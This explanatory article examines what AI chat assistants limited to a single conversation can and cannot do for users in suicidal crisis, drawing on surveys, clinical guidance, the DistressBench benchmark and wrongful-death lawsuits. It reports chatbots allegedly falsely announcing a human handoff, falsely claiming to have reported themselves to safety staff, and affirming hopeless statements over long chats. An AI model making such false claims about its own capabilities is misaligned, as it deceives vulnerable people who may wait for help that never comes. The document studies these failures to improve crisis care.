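# What an AI assistant can and cannot safely do in a crisis when it is confined to one conversation

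## What does it mean for an assistant to be confined to one conversation?

An AI chat assistant is a program that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Most people use them for schoolwork, computer code or everyday questions, but some also write to them in a mental health crisis. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines such a crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope, often with suicidal thoughts, self-injury or trouble functioning. Nearly all the research on assistants in these moments concerns suicide and self-harm.

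Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 adults in the United States who had turned to an AI system during a crisis, and interviewed 16 mental health experts. The respondents described having no professional available or not wanting to burden people they knew. They were volunteers recruited largely through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America, so their accounts are better evidence of why people turn to AI in a crisis than of how many do.

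An assistant confined to one conversation has no memory of earlier chats and cannot follow up or act outside the current one. When it receives a message from someone in crisis, it often has little information and few ways to help beyond its reply. As of late 2026, these limits come mostly from how companies set up their products rather than from the technology, which affects what anyone can reasonably ask of those companies.

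### How many people this concerns

Most of what the public knows about the scale comes from one estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, from which the technology newsletter Platformer calculated a total of 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

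OpenAI warned that these numbers could change materially as its methods improved. Even a small error rate can change the total a lot. Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. If the detection software also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, it would add almost 1,000 people and inflate the total by two thirds unless someone corrected for it. The estimate for users also misses people, because it covers only explicit signs and many people only hint. The order of magnitude is therefore more reliable than the exact figure. The figure also doesn't show how many of these people were in immediate danger or what happened to them afterwards. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate.

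### What the model receives, and when

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the connection to the model as stateless by default, which means the developer's software has to send the full conversation history with every request. When a user types a fifth message, the software sends it along with the first four messages and their replies, and the conversation feels continuous because the model processes all of this text afresh.

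A developer can therefore write some of the earlier "replies" by hand, and the model will continue as if it had produced them, because it has no record of its own to compare them with. Anthropic is testing an option in which its servers store the conversation, which saves developers some work. But a thread expires five minutes after the last request, and the servers delete it within an hour of its last use, so this option doesn't give the model a lasting memory of anyone.

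The text that a model can refer to while it writes a reply has to fit into its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory. The window holds the company's instructions to the model, the user's messages, any documents, and the reply itself. The largest windows hold a million tokens (fragments of words), roughly the length of several novels, so an evening's conversation fits easily, but a chat kept open for months may not. Accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, according to Anthropic. To make room, chat apps may also drop the oldest messages or replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. If a person mentioned a past suicide attempt at the start of a very long chat, that message may no longer be in the window, or may have little effect on the reply.

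The model also runs only when a request arrives. In an ordinary chat, the user's message triggers a request. If the user stops sending messages, the model produces nothing more, however alarming the last message was.

Everything beyond this comes from the product that a company builds around the model. For persistent memory, the product stores notes or past messages and places them in the context window of a later chat. For scheduled messages, the software sends the model a request at a set hour or after some event, then delivers the resulting text to the user. For tools, such as one that sends email, the product lists the available tools in its request. The model's output can then contain an instruction to use one, and the product's software carries it out, blocks it or asks the user for approval first. The software then feeds the result back to the model as more text.

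### Four limits, and who sets them

Four separate limits, often treated as one, restrict what an assistant can do in a crisis. Three of them together confine it to one conversation, and a company with user accounts can now lift all three at least partly. The fourth is that the assistant cannot check who or where the person is, and this limit is still largely technical.

A model on its own has no access to earlier conversations, but a company can choose to give its product that access, and users can often change the setting. OpenAI already passes safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes about earlier signs of risk, into some later ChatGPT conversations. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held with AI companies and clinicians, identifies earlier suicide attempts and self-injury as the most reliable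 indicators of future risk, and notes that most AI systems have no access to that history. Even a perfect memory of earlier chats might not include it, because such memory covers only what the person has typed into the same product.

The lack of follow-up is now plainly a product decision. ChatGPT's Scheduled Tasks can run once, repeat on a timetable or start when an event occurs, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reported. In September 2026 OpenAI went further with Dots, which its *Introducing dots* presents as always-on agents, meaning programs that carry on with tasks while the user is away. In December it extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The advertised uses are errands, such as catching an increase in an internet bill or watching for apartments within a budget. But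 software that can message a user about a bill can also send a check-in, a message after a conversation has ended to ask how the user is. Whether it should do so is a harder question that engineering will not settle.

Some AI assistants can take limited action outside the chat. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reported that OpenAI's Dots agents review a user's connected apps between conversations, with read-only access during these reviews. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reported that subscribers in the United States can approve purchases by a Dot and that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android*, found unreleased code that would let the ordinary ChatGPT app place calls and send texts with the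 user's permission, but in late November the app could still only reply by voice or text.

An assistant's limits come partly from company policy as well as from missing tools. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed suicide or self-harm cases to the police, or that connected users directly to human support instead of giving them the details of a service. They cite OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. This was a policy choice, and people can disagree with the reason for it. OpenAI has since added Trusted Contact, which can alert a person the user has named in advance. When a company says its assistant "cannot" contact anyone, it may mean that the company has chosen not to allow it.

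The limit on checking who and where someone is has been harder to overcome. Typed text doesn't prove a person's age, name or sincerity. The same words might come from a person in danger, a novelist, or a teenager testing the software. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17 in August 2026, but sorting users by age is still difficult. Saltz and Leibowicz note that under-age users can often misstate their age if they don't have to show identity documents. Location is a little easier to determine. ChatGPT shows localized crisis resources, which requires only a rough idea of the user's country or region. That is enough to choose the right telephone number, but far too imprecise to send an ambulance to the user's address.

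A company could do more to establish who and where its users are by requiring identity documents or a phone's precise location, but users would trust it less. Ajmani and colleagues list anonymity among the reasons people in crisis find chatbots appealing, and some of the people who most need help might leave if asked for identification. Even verifying an account would not prove who was using it during a given conversation.

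### What a human crisis responder does

The work of trained people is a standard against which to compare an assistant. Methods differ between services, but contact with a crisis line or a clinician tends to follow a recognisable course.

In QPR (question, persuade, refer), which services teach to the public as well as to helpline staff, the helper begins by asking directly whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan. The answers inform a risk assessment, for which clinicians commonly use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured set of questions that gives different services a common way to describe how serious the risk is. Clinicians also weigh past attempts, recent losses, isolation and whether the person has the means to act on the thoughts. The most urgent judgement is about imminent risk, the chance that the person may try to end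 their life within hours or days.

Throughout, the responder tries to calm things down. Saltz and Leibowicz describe skilled clinicians as taking the person's pain seriously while gently questioning the conclusions the person draws from it, such as the belief that everyone would be better off without them. Simply agreeing with the person would be easier, but it can do harm.

If the distress eases enough, the helper and the person can write a safety plan together. This is a short document listing the person's own warning signs, steps that help them cope, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Giving out a crisis line number is a cold referral, which leaves the person to make contact alone, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that it is not a safety plan. In a warm handoff, the first helper connects the person to the next helper and stays until contact is made. The primer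 cites research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. This is only indirect evidence for using them in a suicidal crisis.

The last two steps reach beyond the first contact. Some services call back in the following days to ask how the person is and whether they got through to anyone. In a small minority of contacts, when a responder judges the danger imminent and cannot reduce it by talking, the service turns to active rescue, which means sending police or medical help with or without the person's consent. Active rescue can save a life, but it can also lead to a forced hospital stay, and people from some minority groups face a higher risk of police violence when officers arrive. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that some avoid helplines because of these risks.

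A volunteer on a crisis line has some of the same limits as an AI assistant. Callers are often strangers, may give no name, and can hang up at any point. But the volunteer works inside an organisation with supervisors, protocols and a way to reach emergency services. A language model, likewise, can do only what the product around it allows, so it is fairer to compare the crisis line with the whole product than the volunteer with the model.

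### Why one assessment does not last

Calling back makes sense because suicidal risk changes. It ranges from a passive wish to be dead, through active thoughts, planning and intent, to preparation and an attempt, and people move in both directions along that range. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people can approach a crisis and return to stability, sometimes within a single conversation. An assessment describes only the moment when it is made, so a person who sounded steadier at the end of a chat on Tuesday may be in danger by Saturday. Someone who wrote something frightening at midnight may also be past the worst by the time anybody reads it.

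Some in the field doubt that responders should assign risk levels at all. Someone rated "low-risk" may act soon afterwards on thoughts they never voiced, and a "high-risk" rating can lead to harmful treatment for someone whose distress has already passed. The primer quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If an assistant misses the hour of danger, the person may die, but if it treated every high-risk message as an emergency, it would be wrong about most of the people it alarmed.

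### A case to test designs on

The following case is invented. On a weekday evening, a man in his forties writes to a general-purpose assistant. He has lost his job after eleven years and has not told his brother, his only close family. He writes that he cannot see things getting better, but he does not mention suicide. The exchange lasts about twenty minutes, then he thanks the assistant and closes the app.

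On day four he opens a new chat and asks how to transfer ownership of his car and his dog to his brother. People often ask this for ordinary reasons, and an assistant that has only this chat will explain the paperwork. Read together with the first conversation, the question suggests that he may be putting his affairs in order. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same general pattern, in which a later request looks benign on its own and raises concern only when combined with an earlier one. Even with the earlier chat, his reason would remain uncertain, because he has no salary and may simply be unable to afford a car and a dog.

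On the ninth night, a little after one o'clock, he starts a third chat and writes that he has decided to end his life. The assistant asks whether he is safe right now, and he does not answer. The assistant cannot tell from his silence whether he has fallen asleep, has rung his brother or is in immediate danger. The company's servers hold all three chats, an email address and a rough location, but he has never given his surname or his street.

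## What does that confinement rule out in a crisis, and what does it leave?

An experienced crisis worker who received the man's message on the ninth night would probably compare it with his earlier messages, arrange to speak to him again the next day and bring in a colleague. These steps require records, further days at work and other people. An assistant that has only the third chat can say it is doing these things but cannot do them, and the man cannot tell from the screen which of its statements are true.

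### Acts that need more than one chat

An assistant without memory can't observe whether risk is rising over several days because it sees only one conversation, which is why the question about the car and the dog looked harmless. The assistant can still ask the man whether tonight feels worse than last week, and his answer is useful, although he is recalling that week while in great distress. It can also notice changes within the current conversation, but it has no grounds for comparing him with earlier days by saying "you seem better than before".

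An assistant can check back only if the product has software that will start a new request later. Without it, "I'll check in with you tomorrow" is false. A model trained on human writing easily produces such sentences because people often write them to each other. The man might then put off ringing his brother because he expects someone to check on him in the morning. When no message arrives, he may take it as one more sign that nobody cares. The assistant can honestly invite him to write again, as long as it doesn't suggest that it will remember any of this conversation.

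Crisis workers often ask a person to put dangerous items out of reach. Only someone in the room can confirm that the man has done so, and the assistant can neither check his surroundings nor send anyone who could. If he types "done", he may have moved the items, or he may want the questions to end. Even a photograph would show only part of a room at one moment. The assistant can ask him to move the items and ask whether someone else could keep them for a while, but it should not treat his reply as confirmation. A volunteer on a telephone line has nearly the same problem, but may be able to speak to somebody else in the house.

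Declaring someone safe also requires a prediction. Saltz and Leibowicz write that nobody can predict with any certainty whether a person will attempt suicide, and they are writing about clinicians, who can ask about the person's history. An assistant confined to one chat has less information and will never learn if it was wrong. If the man writes that he feels calmer, it can acknowledge that and ask how he will spend the next few hours. Telling him "You're safe now" would be a prediction about those hours, and it would give both of them a reason to stop talking.

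An AI assistant cannot safely be someone's only source of continuing care, because all four limits apply. Anthropic's safety commitment tells users that Claude is no substitute for professional mental health care, but individual replies can still suggest otherwise. Covering a lawsuit over the suicide of Austin Gordon, 404 Media quotes a ChatGPT reply promising him that he could keep talking to it whatever he did. No reply can guarantee that, because the company can change or withdraw the model or close the account.

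For some people, an assistant is the only help available at one in the morning. It can accept that role and still use the conversation to help them tell someone else what is happening by the weekend.

### A handoff with nobody at the other end

An assistant that cannot act outside the chat cannot truthfully tell a person that a human has taken over, because it has no way to contact that human or confirm that they have responded. The best-known allegation about such a claim concerns Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate of Texas A&M University who died by suicide on 25 July 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that November.

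*‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’*, a CNN report by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, describes two such messages. Early in July, ChatGPT told Shamblin that it was handing the conversation to a human trained to support him, and to "hang tight". When he asked whether it could really do that, it said that it could not, and that the message appeared automatically when things got heavy. On the night he died, more than four hours into the conversation, ChatGPT again announced that a human would take over, but the replies still came from ChatGPT. The family alleges that the product had no such feature. According to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the law firm McGuireWoods' note on the complaint, the parents cite the false handoff to support their claim that OpenAI deliberately aided a suicide.

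OpenAI told CNN that it was reviewing the filings. The suit has been part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco since February 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by lawyers for the family. CNN reviewed nearly 70 pages of chats from the last hours, so the evidence that the message appeared is fairly good. It is unknown how the message affected him or where it came from. The explanation that it "pops up automatically" was a model's output, and a model may have no information about how its own product works. Either the explanation was right and somebody at the company wrote a false sentence and set it to appear automatically, or the model generated both the false handoff and the false explanation.

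The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), a firm acting for the plaintiffs, summarises two other suits filed on the same day that contain similar allegations. Joshua Enneking, who was 26, asked ChatGPT what would lead its human reviewers to report a chat. It replied that reviewers rarely escalated chats to the authorities, and usually only for imminent plans with specifics. According to the firm, he then described such plans over several hours on the day he died in August 2025, and waited for help that never came. OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time. If the quotation is accurate, ChatGPT had told him what could prompt a report that nobody was going to make.

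Allan Brooks, who survived what the firm describes as a mental health crisis, asked ChatGPT to report its own falsehoods to OpenAI's safety staff. ChatGPT allegedly replied that it had, though it had no way to do so.

An assistant therefore must not state or imply a capability it lacks. Someone who believes that help is coming has good reason to wait, and if the belief is false, they lose time in which they might have called a friend. If they realize the claim is false, as Shamblin seems to have done in early July, they learn to distrust the product's messages about help, even though the next one may contain a real phone number. A true announcement that help is coming can do a lot of good, so an assistant may make one when it has evidence. When a product does send an alert, its software can add a confirmation to the text that the model receives. Without that confirmation, the model should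 not write that anyone knows about the crisis.

The rule covers hints as well as statements. "Stay where you are" suggests that someone is on the way, and "talk tomorrow" suggests that the assistant will remember this conversation and has arranged to continue it. The rule also covers understating what the product does. "Nobody else will ever read this" is false if company staff review flagged chats or if the user has set up a trusted contact. A model cannot find these things out for itself, so the company has to describe the product accurately in the model's instructions and keep that description up to date.

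### Promises that reassure the helper

Clinicians have asked patients to agree to no-suicide contracts, in which the patient promises, in speech or in writing, not to attempt suicide and to seek professional help in a crisis. *Safety Planning*, a research review by Schuster, Jones and Qadri (2021), found no evidence that these contracts reduce suicidal behaviour, although they may ease the clinician's worry.

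A lack of evidence doesn't prove that the contracts never help, but Schuster and colleagues also give reasons to expect harm. A patient may feel coerced, or may hide suicidal thoughts for fear of disappointing the clinician by breaking the agreement, which leaves the clinician reassured but less informed. Because the contracts can make the real risk harder to judge, clinical guidelines caution against them.

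An assistant can end up doing the same thing with a line like "promise me you'll still be here tomorrow". It is in a worse position than the clinician, who will probably see the patient again and may notice that something is wrong. The model has no worry for a promise to ease, but the company does, and a transcript that ends with a promise looks like a success to staff who read it later and to any automated grader that scores how conversations end. Developers who train on such scores may produce assistants that are good at getting users to make promises.

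### What one conversation still allows

An assistant confined to one conversation can still do a good deal. Saltz and Leibowicz describe five behaviours that four licensed mental health professionals defined for Santos and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of chatbots. In a good reply, the assistant names the risk openly, expresses concern, encourages the person to seek help, gives a specific resource and invites them to keep talking. None of these requires memory, follow-up or any power outside the chat.

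Asking directly is easy and works immediately. The man on the ninth night has said what he intends, but the assistant still doesn't know whether he has already hurt himself, is alone or has the means at hand. What it should suggest first depends on the answers. The assistant can also help someone calm down through text. ChatGPT, for example, may offer a grounding exercise, in which a person turns their attention to things they can see, hear and touch.

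A safety plan works around the assistant's lack of memory because the person keeps the record. The standard version that Schuster and colleagues describe has six parts: warning signs, coping steps, people and places that offer distraction, family or friends who can help, professionals and services to contact, and safer surroundings.

The plan should be brief, easy to read and in the person's own words. An assistant can ask the questions and tidy up the answers, but it shouldn't fill gaps with stock suggestions, because those would be other people's coping steps. The worksheet used at one reviewer's hospital in Omaha ends with questions that would suit a chat well: what might stop you from following this plan, who will you share it with, and where will you keep it?

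That last question matters most for a confined assistant. A plan that exists only in a chat window is easy to lose, so the assistant should ask the person to copy it onto paper or save it on their phone. Drawing on work with US veterans, Schuster and colleagues write that having the plan at hand spares people from having to solve problems when they can't think clearly. In one study they cite, 96% of patients still had their copy a week after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but about 37% had used it. Most clinical trials testing whether plans prevent suicide attempts combined the plan with human follow-up.

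At one in the morning there may not be time for all six parts. The two most useful are then the name of someone to contact now and some distance from anything dangerous. To help with the contact, the assistant can ask who in the man's life has been kind to him lately, draft a two-line text for him to send, and suggest what to say if the person picks up half asleep.

The assistant can also stay in the conversation while he does it, but only in the sense that it will reply whenever he writes. This is the closest a confined assistant gets to a warm handoff, and it falls well short of one because the assistant can't make the connection or hear whether anyone answered.

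Finally, the assistant can state its limits, though this is the easiest of its options to do badly. A paragraph of disclaimers at the top of a reply reads like a refusal to help. The assistant can instead explain, in one plain sentence next to the suggested action, why the person has to take it themselves.

### A reply for the ninth night

Suppose that the product places the man in the United States. A reply to his message might run as follows.

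> You've written that you have decided to end your life, and I'm taking that seriously. Have you already done something to hurt yourself, or are you about to? If so, please call 911 now, because I can't call anyone or send anyone to you. If you have anything near you that you might use, please put it somewhere hard to get to. Who could you call right now, even if it wakes them? You can also call or text 988, which is open all night, and you can keep writing to me while you wait. I can't check on you once you leave this chat, so please let one person know tonight how bad things are.

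The opening repeats his decision in plain words so that he knows he has been understood and doesn't need to hint or argue for it. The question about hurting himself distinguishes a medical emergency from a crisis in which there is still time to talk. "Please call 911 now" comes immediately after, with the reason he has to make the call himself, so that he doesn't think the assistant will do it.

The assistant asks him to move dangerous items without naming any, because a list could put ideas in his head, and it doesn't ask him to prove that he has done so. It includes "even if it wakes them" because a person who fears being a burden is likely to object to waking someone at that hour. It asks "who" without mentioning his brother, because the brother appears only in the earlier chats. It gives the number for the 988 crisis line along with an offer to keep talking, so that he doesn't have to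 choose between them. In the final sentence, it admits that nobody will follow up and gives that as a reason to tell someone.

A counsellor would say much less in one turn, and would probably ask one question and wait, but a counsellor can speak again if the man goes quiet. In the invented case, the assistant asked only whether he was safe, which left him without a number to call. A confined assistant's first reply has to help him even if it is the last one he reads. That makes it longer, and a long reply is harder for someone in that state to take in. Nobody has tested these sentences, and a clinician might well cut or reorder them.

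### Whether to stop or keep talking

Most of this assumes that the conversation should continue, but some people think it should not. In a hard stop, the product ends the conversation or replies only with a crisis number once it detects talk of suicide. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary of Google's policy for its Gemini assistant as of February 2026, if the software rates a message as very likely to concern self-harm or suicide, Gemini points to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation.

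According to CNN, OpenAI trained the first versions of ChatGPT, in 2022, to answer questions about self-harm with "I can't answer that", but its later guidelines called for giving users a space to feel heard while encouraging them to seek support. *ChatGPT Parent Company Allegedly Dismantled Safety Protocols Before Teen’s Death*, an article on Daily Citizen, an advocacy group's news site, reports a claim by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. They claim that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed the model "not to change or quit the conversation" when a user raised self-harm. A member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that ChatGPT kept talking by design, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, so that point is hardly in dispute, but the parties disagree about whether the design was reasonable.

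Saltz and Leibowicz argue against hard stops because an assistant that cuts off someone it could help effectively abandons them, which may itself be a harm. They add that how a referral is made matters as much as the referral, so giving a helpline number and ending the conversation may satisfy a policy and still be poor care. Some people who write to a chatbot may also have already ruled out a helpline. The primer also cites an evaluation by Judd and colleagues (2025) of an openly available model, OLMo-2, which became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk mounted, the opposite of what clinicians would do.

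The first argument for hard stops is that safeguards tend to weaken in long chats, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged. By CNN's account, ChatGPT first gave Shamblin a hotline number on his last night after about four and a half hours, and mostly affirmed what he wrote until then. A product that had given him the number and ended the conversation in its first minutes would not have sent the messages that followed. His parents want a court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide or self-harm. The Raines have asked for a similar feature, CNN reported.

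Dependence is the other part of the case. A person in distress can come to rely on an assistant that is always patient instead of turning to someone who could act. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a warning from Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, that a chatbot's empathetic tone can feel helpful to teenagers while it delays human help.

The court cases cannot settle whether an assistant should use hard stops. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI's defence in the Raine case includes the claim that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. Supporters of hard stops will reply that it should have stopped after the first few, while opponents will note that repeated referrals did not get him to help, and nobody knows what he would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversation.

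The survey by Ajmani and colleagues is the best available evidence on what people do after such conversations. They asked 53 respondents to recall one memorable occasion and describe in writing what prompted it, why they turned to AI, what they asked for and what they did next. Three researchers coded the answers independently. The team also interviewed 16 experts for about an hour each. Six were practising clinicians, and the others were mostly advocates for particular communities.

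Afterwards, 60% of the respondents took a step that research supports in ordinary crisis care: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. So about 20 of the 53 turned to another person. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers count as a sign that the moment had eased.

None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even those whose chatbot kept recommending one. One said they grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and then went to bed without calling.

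Ajmani and colleagues conclude that people often aren't ready to act on a referral when they receive it. They propose "bridge conversations," in which the assistant helps the person choose someone to contact, work out what to say and deal with whatever is holding them back. Several of the experts suggested openings of this kind, such as asking whether the person has somewhere to go or someone to see tomorrow. The researchers would keep the helpline as one option among several, and warn that a bridge conversation may not suit someone who needs emergency help immediately.

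The study gives little support for any firm view on suicidal crises. Only four respondents said they had been actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. There was no comparison group, so many of the 60% might have taken the same steps anyway. The volunteers wrote from memory, and the researchers saw no transcripts. Of those who responded, 79% were satisfied with the exchange, and people who died could not answer. Even in a random sample, which this wasn't, finding no helpline calls among 53 people would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The study also doesn't clearly test a hard stop, because the frustrated respondent's chatbot repeated the number without ending the chat.

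Still, the survey makes it hard to assume that someone whose conversation is closed will phone for help. The families' proposal is also very broad. Ending every chat in which someone discusses suicide would shut out a widow trying to make sense of a death and a student who wants to know how to help a flatmate. Dependence shows in a pattern over weeks, which an assistant without memory cannot see, so a hard stop would treat someone's first frightened message the same as their fiftieth.

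The argument about long chats is harder to answer, but it supports changing the conversation more clearly than ending it. An assistant can refuse to discuss methods, drop a role-play and stop agreeing with hopeless statements while still replying. OpenAI has taken a similar step by moving sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. If a company knows that its safeguards weaken after some hours, it could switch the assistant to a narrow crisis mode well before then, with short replies that keep returning to who the person can contact. If the company can't keep even that mode safe, ending the conversation with a phone number for help is better than letting it continue. But that would be an admission that the product can't handle these conversations safely, and it would be a poor standard for products that can.

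### What the developers have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and parts of them bear on these limits. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), since replaced, used self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model can do by simply following orders. It called such cases particularly challenging because the user's freedom conflicts directly with preventing harm. Under that version, the model should generally obey users and developers, but certain categories of instruction require refusal or extra caution.

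The same version recommends that the model express uncertainty and stay within bounds, to limit the damage from factual errors. An assistant that announces a handoff that doesn't exist is making a factual error about itself, so the advice applies. OpenAI comes closer to the rule about capabilities in its principles for users under 18, where it tells the model to be transparent by setting clear expectations. An adult in crisis needs that just as much. On dependence, OpenAI has listed emotional reliance on AI as a focus of its safety work, alongside self-harm and suicide.

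Anthropic's counterpart is a long statement of values and priorities that it calls a constitution. The constitution directs Claude to steer users towards emergency services or basic safety guidance when there is a risk to human life, according to ChatAI's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s Constitution With New Detail on Safety, Ethics, and Helpfulness*. Anthropic also uses a separate classifier that scans conversations on Claude's website and, when it finds signs of suicidal thoughts, triggers a banner with ways to reach human support, as the company explained in December 2025. The banner is part of the page, so it appears whatever the model writes.

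Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. A model with good written principles can therefore still falsely tell someone that help is on the way. Ordinary software could catch many such claims. If a draft reply says someone has been alerted but the product's log shows no alert, the product can hold the reply back and have the model write another.

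## How well do assistants do what one conversation allows?

Written principles show what a developer wants from a model. To find out what models write to people in crisis, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a scoring scheme. The most detailed one for suicide and self-harm is *DistressBench*, from the data company Scale AI. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) used it to test 25 models from ten developers.

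### How DistressBench works

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations in English. The cases include suicidal thoughts, planning, the days after a suicide attempt, self-injury, grief and psychosis. In 299 of the conversations the user sends one message, and in nearly all the others three. The model under test writes every reply without seeing the scoring criteria.

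Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria. One might be to give the number of the 988 crisis line, and another to acknowledge the person's pain without agreeing that things are hopeless. A language model drafted most of the lists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria, added 1,731 more and gave each one a weight from 1 to 20. The score is a simple fraction:

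score = total weight of the criteria the reply meets ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a list had only the two criteria above, weighted 18 for the crisis line and 12 for the acknowledgement. A warm reply that left out the crisis line number would score 12/30, or 40%.

Grading every reply by hand would have required about half a million decisions, so three AI models judged whether each reply met each criterion, and the majority decided. To check the judges, three clinicians independently graded replies to 75 of the tasks. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.73 between the judges and the clinicians and 0.64 among the clinicians themselves. This is good evidence that the judges apply the criteria much as a clinician would.

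The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria. The median model met 71.4%, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, met 41.2%. The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria and usually started from a model's draft. Their score shows that a reply can meet nearly all the criteria, but it is weak evidence of how a counsellor would do unprepared. The median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations.

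Muse Spark's lead calls for some caution. Its typical reply is 747 words long, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark fell to seventh place. The sample reply for the ninth night has fewer than 120 words, and a man in acute distress might not finish one six times as long. Meta also bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, although a second panel of judges, none of them made by Meta, ranked the same five models highest, in the same order.

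The criteria fall into seven groups, and the scores differ widely between them.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate, with practical steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
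| Say that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models do well when a good reply only has to avoid something, such as a lecture or dangerous advice, but worse when it has to add something useful. The median score for de-escalation was only 46.0%, although a confined assistant can do this without memory, follow-up or outside tools. The best model scored 74.6%, which suggests that other developers' models could do much better.

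The 8.3% for disclaimers is less worrying than it looks. The drafting model automatically put a disclaimer criterion into every list, and dropping these criteria raised scores by at most four points without changing the order of the models. The disclaimer criteria also concern a different kind of honesty from the one at issue in the Shamblin case, and none of the seven groups specifically covers whether a reply falsely says that a human is taking over.

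### What the 35% figure means

Press coverage concentrated on one result. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) misreported the finding both in its headline, which gives a share of chatbots, and in its text, which says that models failed to refer users to resources such as suicide hotlines in 35% of test conversations.

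The figure is what Rein and colleagues call the recognition-action gap. It is a conditional probability:

P(the final reply misses at least one resource criterion, given that it meets every recognition criterion)

The count includes only conversations in which the reply showed that the model had recognised the crisis. There were 36,337 of these across all models and three runs of each. In 12,824 of them (35.3%), the final reply missed at least one step towards help that the clinician had asked for. Those 12,824 make up about 24% of all conversations that had both kinds of criteria, whether or not the model recognised the crisis. Even the best model missed a step in 15.9% of the conversations where it recognised the crisis.

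A reply that urges someone to ring a sister and see a doctor still counts towards the 35.3% if it leaves out the 988 number that the clinician wanted. Rein and colleagues therefore examined a random sample of 200 of the conversations in that group. In 94.5% of them the model encouraged the person to contact some human source of help, and in 77% it named a crisis line or emergency service. In 8%, it offered no route to human help that suited the level of risk.

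Multiplying those shares by 35.3% gives roughly 2% of recognised crisis conversations in which the model offered no human help, and 3% in which it offered none that was adequate. These are rough estimates, because a language model did the first round of coding and one of the researchers checked 20 of the 200.

The gap is still a fault. In 18% of the sample, the last reply gave no way to reach a person. In about a fifth of the longer conversations, an earlier reply had included one but later replies left it out. Users can scroll up to find it, but someone struggling to think at one in the morning may read only the latest message. Many of the other replies gave general advice to reach out where the clinician had wanted a particular service or safety step.

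Models may leave these steps out because they rank replies differently from clinicians. Rein and colleagues showed each of 22 models one of its own inadequate replies next to a reply that met the missed criterion, and asked which was the better message to send. Separately, they told the model the criterion and asked which reply met it. In cases that accounted for 85% of the lost score, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but had not preferred it. When the missing item was a crisis resource, the models defended leaving it out 39% of the time in their written reasons.

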